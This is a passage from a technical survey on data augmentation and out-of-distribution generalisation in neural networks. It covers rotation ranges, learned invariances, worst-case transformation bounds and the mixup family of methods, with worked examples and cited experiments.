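The support grows only if some transformations move examples outside it, a condition that Bouyahia and colleagues also state. If the data distribution is already invariant under the transformations, augmentation leaves it unchanged. This case is easy to create by accident. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) points out that a round Gaussian cloud of points has the same distribution after any rotation, so a test on rotated clouds would use familiar data. Its experiment instead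 uses a fixed layout of points plus some noise, so that rotation produces unfamiliar inputs.

### Common transformations and their combinations

*Stride Independent Patching for Deep Learning* (2026) rotates each image by up to 45 degrees either way, rescales it by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, shifts it by up to 10 pixels, shears it by up to 15 degrees and multiplies its brightness by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The label is a mask that marks a region of the image pixel by pixel, so when the image is rotated, the mask has to be rotated with it. A brightness change leaves the mask as it was.

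Random crops often just shift the image. CIFAR-100 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. The standard crop, which *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (2026) also uses, adds 4 mirrored pixels on every side and cuts out a random 32-by-32 square. That allows 81 positions, or 162 versions of each photograph with left-right flips. If the photographers framed their subjects loosely, they could have taken most of these versions themselves.

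The same work has two settings for colour. The weak one multiplies brightness, contrast and saturation by factors between 0.8 and 1.25. The strong one uses factors from 0.5 to 0.8 and from 1.25 to 2. If all training slides were equally bright, the strong setting would cover a scanner that made them 1.5 times as bright, but the weak one would not.

If half the copies are rotated and the other half are darkened, no copy has both changes. RandAugment (Cubuk et al., 2020) combines changes by drawing several operations at random from a list of 14, including rotation, shearing and contrast, and applying them in turn at a shared strength. Two draws give $14\times14=196$ possible sequences. Two of these pair rotation with a brightness change, so about 1% of the copies cover that combination. The training data therefore includes many combinations, but each makes up only a small share of the copies.

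### How far a range of rotations reaches

Suppose that people write digits with a tilt spread uniformly within 10 degrees of upright, and that we rotate each digit by an angle spread uniformly within 30 degrees. The copies then have tilts of up to 40 degrees either way, but not in equal numbers. The density of the tilt $s$, in degrees, is

$$p(s)=\begin{cases}1/60 & |s|\le 20\\ (40-|s|)/1200 & 20<|s|\le 40\\ 0 & |s|>40.\end{cases}$$

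A copy is tilted by 39 degrees only if the original digit already leaned almost as far as the most tilted one and was then rotated by close to the maximum in the same direction. Only 1 copy in 12 is tilted by more than 30 degrees.

This affects the earlier guarantee that the risk in a new environment is at most $B$ times the augmented risk. For digits tilted uniformly between 30 and 35 degrees, the test density is 1/5 and the augmented density falls as low as 5/1200, so $B=48$. An error rate of 1% on the copies would then guarantee only that the error rate on these digits is at most 48%. If the new digits range up to 40 degrees, no finite $B$ works, even though every tilt below 40 is in the support. The guarantee does not cover a test at 60 degrees, however many copies we make.

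Widening the range fixes this at a price:

| Rotation, either way | Tilts covered | Copies beyond 30° | Copies within the original 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | up to 40° | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| 60° | up to 70° | 50% | 16.7% |
| 80° | up to 90° | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 180° | all | 83.3% | 5.6% |

The rotations in the last row also fail to preserve the labels. A 6 turned by 90 degrees one way looks like a 9 turned by 90 degrees the other way, so the two classes begin to overlap once tilts pass 90 degrees. With rotations through the full circle, each of these shapes is equally likely to be a 6 or a 9. If the handwriting gives no other clue, a classifier gets half of the 6s and 9s wrong, which is 10% of all digits when the ten classes are equally common. These errors include upright digits that it could have read correctly if trained without augmentation.

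Some methods learn the range of transformations from the data. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) introduces Augerino, which trains the range together with the network and rewards wider ranges. The range grows until the transformations start to raise the training loss, for example by turning a 6 into a 9. When the task was to predict the angle of a rotated face, the range shrank to 0.003 radians, less than a fifth of a degree. Rotating a face changes its angle but not its identity, so whether a transformation keeps the label depends on what the network has to predict.

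A single rotation range often doesn't suit all images. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) reports that in one experiment Augerino's shared range was too wide for 6s and 9s, which lowered accuracy. A version with a separate range for each digit learned wider ranges for 0, 1 and 8. But on data with only small rotations, it was no more accurate, scoring 98.18% against 98.55% for the shared range.

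*Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (Miao, Rainforth and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that learns a separate range of transformations for each image. In one test, the label records whether a cartoon figure is upright or upside down, and the figures start with tilts of up to 45 degrees. A figure that leans 40 degrees to the right can turn another 50 degrees to the right or 130 degrees to the left before its label changes. A single range for all figures would have to stop at 45 degrees in each direction to keep every label correct, whereas the learned ranges came close to each figure's true limits.

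All these methods depend on conflicts in the training data. If the data contained 6s but no 9s, nothing would stop the rotation range from growing to a full circle, and a 9 at test time would then look like a 6. Outside the support of the training data, someone still has to know which changes keep the label, and this partly requires causal knowledge.

### Guarantees for the worst transformation

Augmented training minimises an average over transformations. A new environment may correspond to one particular transformation, such as a camera mounted at an angle, and a low average does not rule out a high error there. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, therefore study the worst case. They take a set $\mathcal T$ of known transformations, a set $\mathcal H$ of candidate classifiers with two possible labels,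 and look for a classifier $h$ that keeps down

$$\sup_{T\in\mathcal T}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[h(T(x))\neq y\big].$$

This is again the worst-case risk, where the test distributions are transformed versions of the training distribution and may lie entirely outside its support. The impossibility theorem of Christiansen and colleagues does not apply, because we assume that each transformed input keeps its label.

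The direct method is to choose the classifier whose highest training error over all the transformations is lowest. The number of examples this needs depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of classifiers is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers on a line that label everything above some cut-off positive have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative.

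The relevant set here is $\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T$, which contains every classifier that first applies some $T$ and then some $h$. Shifting the line leaves the cut-off classifiers as they were, with a different cut-off. Reflecting it adds classifiers that label everything *below* a cut-off positive, and the VC dimension rises to 2. Montasser and colleagues prove that a number of examples of order

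$$\frac{\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for the worst-case error to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best that $\mathcal H$ allows, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Adding transformations can greatly increase the number of examples needed. In some cases $\mathcal H$ has VC dimension 1 but $\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T$ has an arbitrarily large VC dimension, and any method that must return a classifier from $\mathcal H$ needs correspondingly many examples. For a finite set of transformations, however, the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of their number. Learning $k$ unrelated environments takes a number of examples proportional to $k$, because each needs its own data, whereas a known transformation produces its environment's data from existing examples.

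Linear transformations do not enlarge $\mathcal H$ if its classifiers begin with an unrestricted linear layer. Such a classifier computes $f(Wx)$ for some matrix $W$. Applying a linear transformation $T$ to the input first gives $f(WTx)$, and $WT$ is another matrix, so the combined classifier is already in $\mathcal H$. Rotating an image is linear because each new pixel is a fixed weighted average of old ones. Scaling the brightness is also linear, as long as no pixel hits its maximum.

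Montasser and colleagues include convolutional networks among their examples, but the argument does not directly apply to them. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, so rotating the image before applying the layer generally gives a combined matrix that no such layer can represent.

Plain data augmentation is enough when some classifier in $\mathcal H$ makes no errors under any of the transformations. We add every transformed copy to the training set and run ERM once. The resulting classifier fits all the copies perfectly, and with enough examples its error is at most $\varepsilon$ under every transformation. The number of examples needed grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to a logarithmic factor.

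If no classifier is perfect, a low average error can hide a high error under one transformation. For example, with ten transformations, one classifier might make no errors under nine and 50% under the tenth, while another makes 10% under each. Their averages are 5% and 10%, so ordinary training selects the first, despite its worst case of 50%. Allowing transformations that turn 6s into 9s rules out a perfect classifier, because none can then label every copy correctly.

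The remedy is a repeated game between a learner and an adversary. In each round, the learner trains on transformed copies of the data, sampled according to the current weight of each transformation. The adversary then raises the weights of the transformations with high error. The final prediction comes from a classifier picked at random from all the rounds. The theorem requires $8\ln|\mathcal T|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, or about 3,700 classifiers for 100 transformations and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Training that many large networks is impractical, so for them the result only proves that the problem is solvable.

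Minimising the worst-case error can also be the wrong goal. In one of Montasser and colleagues' examples, a classifier has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations, and another has 49% under all three. Their worst cases are equal, so minimising the worst case does not favour either one. A single transformation that destroys the label can thus make this objective useless for the others. Montasser and colleagues suggest seeking a classifier with low error under as many transformations as possible instead.

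The reduction to ERM covers only finite sets of transformations, because training can't include every transformation in an infinite set. Suppose all the data sit at the point 5 with a negative label, and the transformations add any positive whole number. If training includes shifts of up to 100, a classifier can fit every training copy by labelling everything up to 105 negative and everything above it positive. It then mislabels the point 106, which a shift of 101 produces.

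### A bound for the original distribution

Bouyahia and colleagues ask how far the loss on the augmented training set can be from the risk on the *original* distribution. For $m$ training examples and $n$ randomly drawn transformations, they bound the size of the expected difference by

$$R\left(\sqrt{2K}+\sqrt{\frac{2J}{m}}+\mathbb E\left[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sqrt{\frac{2J_i}{n}}\right]\right).$$

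The constant $R$ reflects how variable the loss is and equals 1/2 for a loss between 0 and 1. $J$ and $J_i$ are amounts of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

- $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the augmented distribution is from the original. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of their densities, taken over original examples.
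- $J$ measures how much the learned weights reveal about the training examples. It is high when a network memorises them.
- $J_i$ measures how much the weights reveal about which transformations happened to be drawn, given example $i$. More copies per example reduce its influence.

To connect all this to the strength of augmentation, Bouyahia and colleagues define the group diameter,

$$\Delta_{\mathcal G}=\sup_{z}\ \mathbb E_{G}\big[d(z,Gz)\big],$$

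the largest average distance that a random transformation moves any example. If the density of the data changes along an orbit at a rate of at most $L_p$, and the augmented density is at least $c$, then the divergence is at most $L_p\Delta_{\mathcal G}/c$. A larger diameter also raises their limit on how much the weights reveal about the transformations. On the other hand, strong transformations blur the differences between individual examples, which should make memorising harder. They conclude that moderate augmentation is best.

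The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the costs. The paper gives no formula for how memorisation falls with the diameter, and its proof that averaging over orbits cannot increase memorisation assumes that the data distribution is already invariant. In that case, augmentation does not extend the distribution's support.

The divergence is also a crude measure of harm. In the digit example, if only the tilt changes, the original density is 1/20 and the augmented density is 1/60 over the original range of tilts. The divergence is therefore $\ln 3$, and for an error rate the first part of the bound alone is 0.74. With rotations of up to 60 degrees, that part rises to 0.95. Yet a network that reads digits equally well at all these tilts would have the same error rate on the original and augmented digits.

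Bouyahia and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. They made ten copies of each image. At strength $s$, the rotations went up to $10s$ degrees and the shifts up to a fraction $s$ of the image's width and height. They estimated the divergence with a classifier that tells originals from copies, and the mutual information with another network.

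On both data sets, the bound followed the measured gap, and the two rose steadily as the augmentation got stronger. The divergence made up most of the bound, while the mutual information stayed fairly stable. Bouyahia and colleagues still describe moderate augmentation as tightening the bound, which is hard to reconcile with curves that only rise. A growing gap need not mean a worse network, because the theorem limits the difference in either direction, and a network can easily do better on clean test images than on the distorted copies it trained on.

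Because the target is the original distribution, wider coverage only loosens this bound. The same step of the proof also works for a new environment with distribution $P$, where the divergence $K$ compares the augmented distribution with $P$ instead of the original. $K$ is infinite if $P$ has inputs that no augmented copy covers, so extending the support can turn an infinite bound into a finite one. For digits tilted between 30 and 35 degrees, the bound is still infinite with rotations of up to 20 degrees. Rotations of up to 30 degrees make it finite, but it still limits the difference in error rates only to a value above 1, which that difference can never exceed anyway.

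### Accuracy inside and outside the training range

In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) tested digit recognition on rotations and shifts beyond those used in training. They placed blue MNIST digits on random checkerboards and rotated them in steps of 36 degrees. Training used the five rotations within 72 degrees of upright, and testing used all ten. They left out the 9s so that no digit could be rotated into another. In a second version, they trained on shifts of up to 4 pixels and tested on larger ones. Digits that moved off one side of the image reappeared on the other.

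The accuracy of an ordinary network peaked inside the training range and fell sharply outside it, for rotations and for shifts in both directions. Accuracy also fell quickly when the network had trained on sideways and vertical shifts separately and was tested on digits shifted both ways at once. This is what the coverage account predicts. But the network had only one linear layer followed by a small classifier, and a convolutional network would probably have handled the shifts better.

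Dinh and Deny also trained a network that learns a rotation step as an operation on its internal representation. At test time, the program repeats the step and searches for the version closest to a familiar upright digit. Accuracy was nearly constant across all rotations, though it dropped somewhat outside the training range. A network can therefore handle new angles without training examples at those angles, but this method assumes that the transformation repeats in a cycle and acts the same way at every step.

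The pattern also appears in larger networks. *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation* (2023) describes tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the test images rotated in two-degree steps. Networks trained on upright photographs did best at zero degrees and worst at 135 and 225. They did better at 180 degrees than at those two angles, which suggests that the angle is only a rough guide to how unfamiliar an image is. Horizontal and vertical edges keep their orientation in an upside-down photograph. Networks trained on all rotations performed equally well at every angle.

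On MNIST, training on rotated digits was a very favourable trade-off. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that accuracy fell by about 55% when networks trained on upright digits were tested on rotated ones, while networks trained on rotated digits lost only 1% to 2% on upright ones.

None of these results rules out learned invariance, the idea that a network trained on varied copies learns to ignore that kind of variation in general. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this more directly. They trained networks on nine digits at eight angles each and on a tenth digit at seven angles, leaving out its upright version. A network that had learned from the nine digits to ignore rotation should recognise the tenth digit when it is upright. Three common designs, including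 a convolutional network and a vision transformer, did far worse on the upright tenth digit than on new examples of the digit and angle combinations used in training. Training for over 1,000 passes did not help.

More angles did help. With eight angles, the nearest training version of the missing digit is 45 degrees away, and with 36 it would be 10 degrees away. Perin and Deny's theory, which treats networks as infinitely wide, also attributes the networks' success to a missing input being close enough to training inputs of its own class, rather than to the networks having learned rotation. So the training data need to cover all, or nearly all, combinations of digit and angle, not just each digit and each angle separately.

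Ordinary augmentation avoids this problem because it applies the same rotations to every class. Perin and Deny also cite theoretical work by Gerken and Kessel on complete augmentation, where the training set includes every transformed version of each example. The average prediction of many networks trained this way is invariant even for inputs unlike the training data. Learned invariance may therefore be genuine when the training set includes all the transformed versions, but weak when some are missing.

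In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026) tested whether gains from one kind of change carry over to others. They retrained ten network designs on point clouds, which describe an object by points on its surface, with copies that were rotated, jittered or partly hidden. An extra loss term pulled the representation of each copy towards that of the original. They then evaluated the networks on a separate benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption.

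Accuracy rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points on partly hidden objects and 13.4 points on simulated laser scans, which also miss part of the object. It improved on corruptions that matched a training change and left room for improvement, but not on other kinds. A control without the extra loss showed that the gains came from the copies, and that the copies alone reduced accuracy on some other corruptions. For one design, average accuracy over all 15 kinds of corruption fell from 80.6% to 78.8%. If augmentation worked mainly as general regularisation, the gains should have been spread much more evenly across the corruptions.

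Augmentation may thoroughly cover a transformation that only resembles the change a network will face. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, found that the Noisy Student family of networks was very robust to rotated images, perhaps because its training included RandAugment. The networks were less robust when the object itself turned, especially out of the plane of the picture. Rotating a photograph of a chair does not reveal the underside of the seat, so no range of image rotations would cover that view.

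## Mixup: training on points between examples

Mixup builds each new example from two existing ones by averaging both their inputs and their labels. Unlike rotations and colour changes, which alter one example at a time, it doesn't require anyone to know which changes keep the label, so the same few lines of code work for photographs, speech and tables of numbers. However, nobody has checked that the averaged labels are right.

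### The algorithm and its weights

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, write each label as a list of probabilities. If the classes are dog and cat, a dog has the label (1, 0) and a cat has (0, 1). At each step, the program draws two training examples and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and trains on

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

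Mixing a dog photo and a cat photo with a weight of 0.7 on the dog produces an image like a double exposure. Each pixel is 70% dog and 30% cat, and the label is (0.7, 0.3). The network trains only on these mixes, although some are almost identical to an original.

The weight comes from a Beta distribution, $\lambda\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$, which is symmetric around 1/2. When $\alpha=1$, all weights are equally likely, and one of the two examples supplies at least 90% of the mix in a fifth of cases. When $\alpha=0.2$, this happens in about two thirds of cases. Mixup becomes ordinary ERM as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and every mix approaches an equal blend as $\alpha$ grows.

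Zhang and colleagues present mixup as a case of vicinal risk minimisation, a principle that Chapelle and colleagues proposed in 2000. ERM measures the loss only at the training examples. Vicinal risk minimisation surrounds each example with a distribution of virtual examples, its vicinity, and minimises the average loss over $m$ draws from these vicinities:

$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_k),\tilde y_k\big).$$

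Adding random noise to inputs and rotating them slightly both fit this description. In mixup, the vicinity of an example is the set of line segments joining it to every other example. Zhang and colleagues write that virtual examples "enlarge the support of the training distribution", so wider coverage was already part of the motivation for mixup in 2017.

Mixup's original results were good for the time. It cut one standard network's test error from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it cut the error of a ResNet-50 trained for 200 passes through the data from 23.6% to 22.1%. Mixup also protected against wrong labels. When half of the CIFAR-10 training labels were random, the final error was 44.6% with ERM and 12.7% with mixup at $\alpha=32$. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, so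 these gains did not require generalising to a new environment.

### Segments, gaps and the convex hull

Every mixup point lies on the line segment between two training examples, so it is always within the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

If the training slides have stain darkness spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging two values gives another value between 0 and 1. The support stays the same, so a hospital whose slides have a darkness of 1.2 is still outside it. Mixup also thins out the data near the edges. With $\alpha=1$, only 3.8% of mixes have a darkness above 0.9, compared with 10% of the original slides.

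Mixup can extend the support if the training data have a gap. Suppose some hospitals have values from 0 to 0.3 and the others from 0.7 to 1. Mixes then fill the gap and cover a new hospital at 0.5. With two features, however, mixing can miss new combinations. If dark thick slides are again the missing combination, mixing a dark thin slide with a pale thick one gives medium darkness and medium thickness, and no mix is both fully dark and fully thick.

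These examples also assume that we can average the darkness itself. Averaging the pixels of a pale patch and a dark patch instead produces an image of two overlaid pieces of tissue, which no hospital would submit. Most of the region that mixup adds in pixel space probably consists of such images, and covering them does not strengthen the earlier guarantee.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) raise a more general difficulty in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They argue from theory and experiments that in any data set with more than 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training examples, even when the environment stays the same. The reason, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its boundary.

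When examples have many features, a new one is unlikely to fall inside the hull of the training examples. To be inside, it must lie within their range in every direction. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and 3,072 independent features, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR image. For any one feature, the new value lies between the lowest and highest training values with probability 999/1001. The probability that this holds for all 3,072 features is about 0.2%, and the probability of being inside the hull is lower still, because this calculation checks only the directions of the axes. Real pixels depend on their neighbours, so the exact figure does not apply to photographs.

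A new photograph from the training environment is by definition inside the support of the training distribution, but it is almost certainly outside the hull of the sample. So we can't tell from a test image's position relative to the hull whether the shift is support-extending. Mixup's gains on ordinary test images must also occur almost entirely at inputs that no mix of training examples could produce.

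Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that an input's closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better than whether it lies inside the hull. Defenders of the coverage account could therefore argue that mixes only need to come close to new inputs. But a mix can be closer to new inputs without being more useful for training. With many independent features of equal spread, the midpoint of two examples is typically 13% closer to a new input than either example is. The average of the whole training set is 29% closer, but training on that single grey blur would teach a network nothing.

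The hull may matter more in the space of a network's internal representations, which has fewer dimensions, but studies disagree on whether test examples fall inside the training hull there. Bonnasse-Gahot reports that most do in the last hidden layer of typical networks. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* reports that they fall well outside it, even in the 64-dimensional last hidden layer of a ResNet.

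Zhang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 is more directly relevant to coverage because they varied the inputs and the labels separately. They tried each method with a weak and a strong penalty on large network weights, and the table shows the better result for each method.

| Training inputs | Labels | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | Original labels | 5.18% |
| Mixes of two images from one class | The shared label | 5.23% |
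| Mixes of any two images | Label of the image with more weight | 5.17% |
| Mixes of any two images | Mixed labels (standard mixup) | 4.24% |

The last two methods cover the same inputs, but only the one with mixed labels improves on ordinary training. Covering the segments between examples is therefore not enough to produce the gain on familiar test images. The comparison does not show what would happen in a new environment that fell in a gap between the training examples.

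### Wrong labels on a curved target

For a numerical target, we can calculate how wrong the mixed labels are. Take $x^2$ again, with training examples at 0 and 2. Their labels are 0 and 4. The midpoint is 1 and its mixed label is 2, but the correct value is 1. For any two inputs $a$ and $b$, the error is

$$\lambda a^2+(1-\lambda)b^2-\big(\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b\big)^2=\lambda(1-\lambda)(a-b)^2.$$

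The error is largest for equal blends and grows with the square of the distance between the two examples. It is at most 0.01 for examples 0.2 apart, but can reach 25 for examples 10 apart. For other smooth functions, the error is at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)(a-b)^2$ times half the largest second derivative.

The Beta parameter $\alpha$ also controls this error, because the average of $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is $\alpha/(4\alpha+2)$. For examples at 0 and 2, the mixed label is too high by 0.29 on average when $\alpha=0.2$, and by 0.67 when $\alpha=1$. A small $\alpha$ therefore keeps the labels nearly right, but mostly by keeping the mixed examples close to the original ones.

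Mixing can introduce errors even when the original labels are correct. With inputs spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and $\alpha=1$, the mixed labels are too high by 1/36, or about 0.028, on average. A flexible model trained with squared error would learn this bias, and collecting more data from $[0,1]$ would not remove it.

The mixed labels are always right only if the target is linear along every segment, and in that case linear regression could use the same assumption without any mixes. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, prove that mixup has no effect on linear least-squares regression. Mixup would therefore not change the line fitted earlier to $x^2$ on $[0,1]$, whereas reflecting the data greatly reduced the error on $[-1,0]$.

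### Manifold intrusion

A blend of a dog and a cat has no true class, so the label (0.7, 0.3) does not contradict anything in the data. But the label can conflict with the data when a blend looks like a real example of another class. In *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) found such cases among handwritten digits, including an equal blend of a certain 1 and a certain 5 that looks like an 8 but that mixup labels half 1 and half 5.

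They call this manifold intrusion. The data manifold is the set of all valid inputs, such as all images that show a readable digit, and each valid input has a single correct class. If a mix of two examples from different classes lands on the manifold, the correct classifier has to give it one class with certainty, but mixup trains the network to predict a label split between the two classes. No classifier can do both, so the network underfits.

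Mixing examples from the same class can cause the same problem. For example, three classes might form rings around a common centre, with radii of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Two points on opposite sides of the outer ring could lie at 2.5 and $-2.5$ along one axis. Mixing them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives a point at 0.5, which is on the innermost ring but has the outer ring's label.

Guo and colleagues propose AdaMixUp, which learns a permitted range of weights for each pair of examples. One extra network takes the pair as input and outputs the range. Another learns to distinguish mixes from original examples, and training favours ranges whose mixes are easy to tell apart from originals. The blend that resembles an 8 would be hard to tell apart from an original, so training would discourage ranges that allow it.

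They compared both methods with an unaugmented baseline on eight data sets. Mixup with its default $\alpha$ increased the error on four of them, including MNIST (from 0.52% to 0.57%) and a version of ImageNet with smaller images (from 53.0% to 54.9%). AdaMixUp beat the baseline and standard mixup on all eight. On CIFAR-100, removing the network that detects intrusion raised AdaMixUp's error from 21.0% to 24.8%, close to the baseline's 25.6%.

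The coverage account does not easily explain these results. The permitted ranges averaged at most 0.035 in width, so AdaMixUp used only a small part of each segment and still did better than standard mixup. It also deliberately places its new examples where real ones do not occur. Part of its advantage may come from training on the original examples as well as the mixes. But it is hard to see how examples chosen to be unlike real inputs could help by covering real test inputs.

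### Mixup as a penalty on the model's derivatives

The rival explanation is that mixup regularises the network by discouraging it from changing its output sharply between examples. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) derive this from the mixup loss in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*.

They first remove the mixed labels. For the usual classification losses, training on a blend labelled 70% dog and 30% cat has the same average effect as labelling that blend "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30% of the time. We can therefore think of each mix as an example that keeps its own label while its input moves part of the way towards another example. With $\alpha=1$, the input moves a third of the way on average.

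Next, they approximate the loss after this move by a second-order Taylor expansion, which uses the model's derivatives at the original input. The result is

$$L_{\text{mix}}\approx L_{\text{ERM}}+R_1+R_2+R_3,$$

where $L_{\text{ERM}}$ is the ordinary training loss. The easiest term to interpret is

$$R_2=\frac{\mathbb E[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h''\big(f(x_i)\big)\;\mathbb E_{r}\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)^\top(r-x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

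Here mixup moves the example $x_i$ a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the way towards $r$, a randomly chosen training input. The product $\nabla f(x_i)^\top(r-x_i)$ is how much the output would change between $x_i$ and $r$ if the model's slope stayed the same as at $x_i$. The factor $h''$ is the curvature of the loss, which for classification is largest when the model is unsure. $R_2$ therefore penalises steep slopes, most heavily in the directions where the training data vary most. $R_1$ also depends on the slope, and on the direction from each example to the average input. $R_3$ depends on the model's second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for a ReLU network.

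Zhang, Deng and colleagues checked the approximation on a small two-dimensional problem with a logistic regression and a two-layer network, and the exact and approximate losses stayed close throughout training. They also proved, for a class of models that includes logistic regression, that this penalty limits overfitting. Their bound depends on the number of dimensions the data occupy, which may be far smaller than the number of features. But the bound applies to risk on the training distribution, so it explains the CIFAR results better than any success in a new environment.

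Carratino and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by splitting the effect of mixup into two parts. Mixup first shrinks all inputs and labels towards their averages, by a quarter of the distance when $\alpha=1$, and then adds random noise to both. Stain values between 0 and 1 would shrink to between 0.125 and 0.875 before the noise spreads them out again. Shrinking the labels also makes the network's predictions less confident.

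Because the noise in an input is correlated with the noise in its label, mixup's penalty pushes the model's slope towards that of a linear regression on the shrunken data, with extra weight on the example in question. Independent noise on the inputs would push the slope towards zero. For $x^2$ on $[0,1]$, the regression slope is close to 1, so the penalty pushes the model towards a sloped straight line rather than a flat one.

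In their most telling experiment, they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without mixing any images. They instead minimised the approximate loss on the shrunken examples, leaving out the unstable term in the second derivatives. The network's training and test performance closely followed that of one trained with real mixup, so a few penalty terms in the loss reproduced the benefit. Mixup also partly replaced another regulariser in the original experiments, where ERM did better with the strong penalty on network weights but mixup did better with the weak one.

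Smoothness could in principle also help in new environments. Carratino and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with two strengths of mixup. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.5 added 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary test images, but 1.0 points on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted images, and 0.7 points on ObjectNet, another shifted test set. Accuracy fell slightly on two sets of video frames. Blends of clean photographs do not look much like corrupted photographs, so the gain on ImageNet-C is easier to explain by regularisation than by coverage. The gain is small, though, and comes from comparing two mixup settings rather than mixup with ERM.

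The theory is also less reliable on unfamiliar images. Since mixup trains on shrunken inputs, Carratino and colleagues suggest shrinking test inputs in the same way and then scaling the prediction back up. This improved accuracy on the ordinary test images of CIFAR and ImageNet. But it reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C from 47.6% to 47.2% at $\alpha=0.5$, and its disadvantage on the corrupted versions of CIFAR grew with the strength of the corruption.

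### A test outside the training range

El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *Mixup Regularization*, tested mixup on inputs outside the training range, where mixing training examples cannot produce new points. The target was $x^3$ plus normal noise with variance 9. They drew 100 training inputs from $[-4,4]$ and test inputs from $[4,6]$, and repeated the experiment ten times. The network had two hidden layers and predicted a distribution for the response. They scored it by squared error and by negative log-likelihood, which is high when a prediction is confident and wrong.

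The experiment compared several variants. Manifold mixup averages the representations in a hidden layer instead of the inputs. Local mixup only combines an example with one of its five nearest neighbours, which keeps $(a-b)^2$ small and the mixed labels nearly correct. El-Laham and colleagues' method, ProbMix, passes the two inputs through the network separately, combines the two predicted distributions, and compares the result with the mixed response. M-ProbMix represents each input by a distribution in a hidden layer and combines the distributions there.

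| Variant | Squared error on $[4,6]$ | Negative log-likelihood on $[4,6]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mixup | Lower than ERM | Much higher than ERM |
| Manifold mixup, local mixup | Similar to ERM, but more variable | Similar to ERM, but more variable |
| ProbMix | Similar to the mixup variants | Poor, but much better in its local version |
| M-ProbMix, with or without neighbours only | Best | Best |

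Standard mixup made the network more confident in its predictions outside the training range, where confidence was less justified. El-Laham and colleagues conclude that the manifold and local versions of ordinary mixup don't improve extrapolation and only make results vary more between runs.

Wider coverage cannot explain any of the improvements, because no average of inputs in $[-4,4]$ exceeds 4. ProbMix and M-ProbMix do not create new inputs at all, since they pass each original input into the network unmixed. The derivative penalty doesn't obviously explain standard mixup's lower squared error either. The best straight line for $x^3$ on $[-4,4]$ has a slope of 9.6, while the true curve has a slope of 48 at the edge of the training range and 108 at $x=6$. A penalty that favours the straight line should make the network rise too slowly. An experiment with one simple function and 100 training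 points is too small to settle what caused the improvement.

A better likelihood did not always mean a more accurate fit. The local version of ProbMix gave suitably wide error bands on $[4,6]$, but its average prediction still missed the target. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues had asked whether mixup could be extended to extrapolate inputs and labels together, which would require mixing weights below 0 or above 1.

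## Mixing across environments and beyond the convex hull

Standard mixup pairs examples at random, regardless of their environment. Other versions choose pairs by environment. Mixing examples from different environments can fill gaps between those environments, as with the stain values between 0.3 and 0.7 earlier. Careful pairing can also weaken a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training environments but not in general. For example, if most photographs of water birds have water in the background, a network may learn to recognise the water instead of the bird.

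Only the second reason can explain an advantage over standard mixup. With three hospitals of equal size, two thirds of random pairs already combine examples from different hospitals. A pairing rule only excludes some of the possible pairs, so it can't widen the support further.

### LISA's two pairing rules

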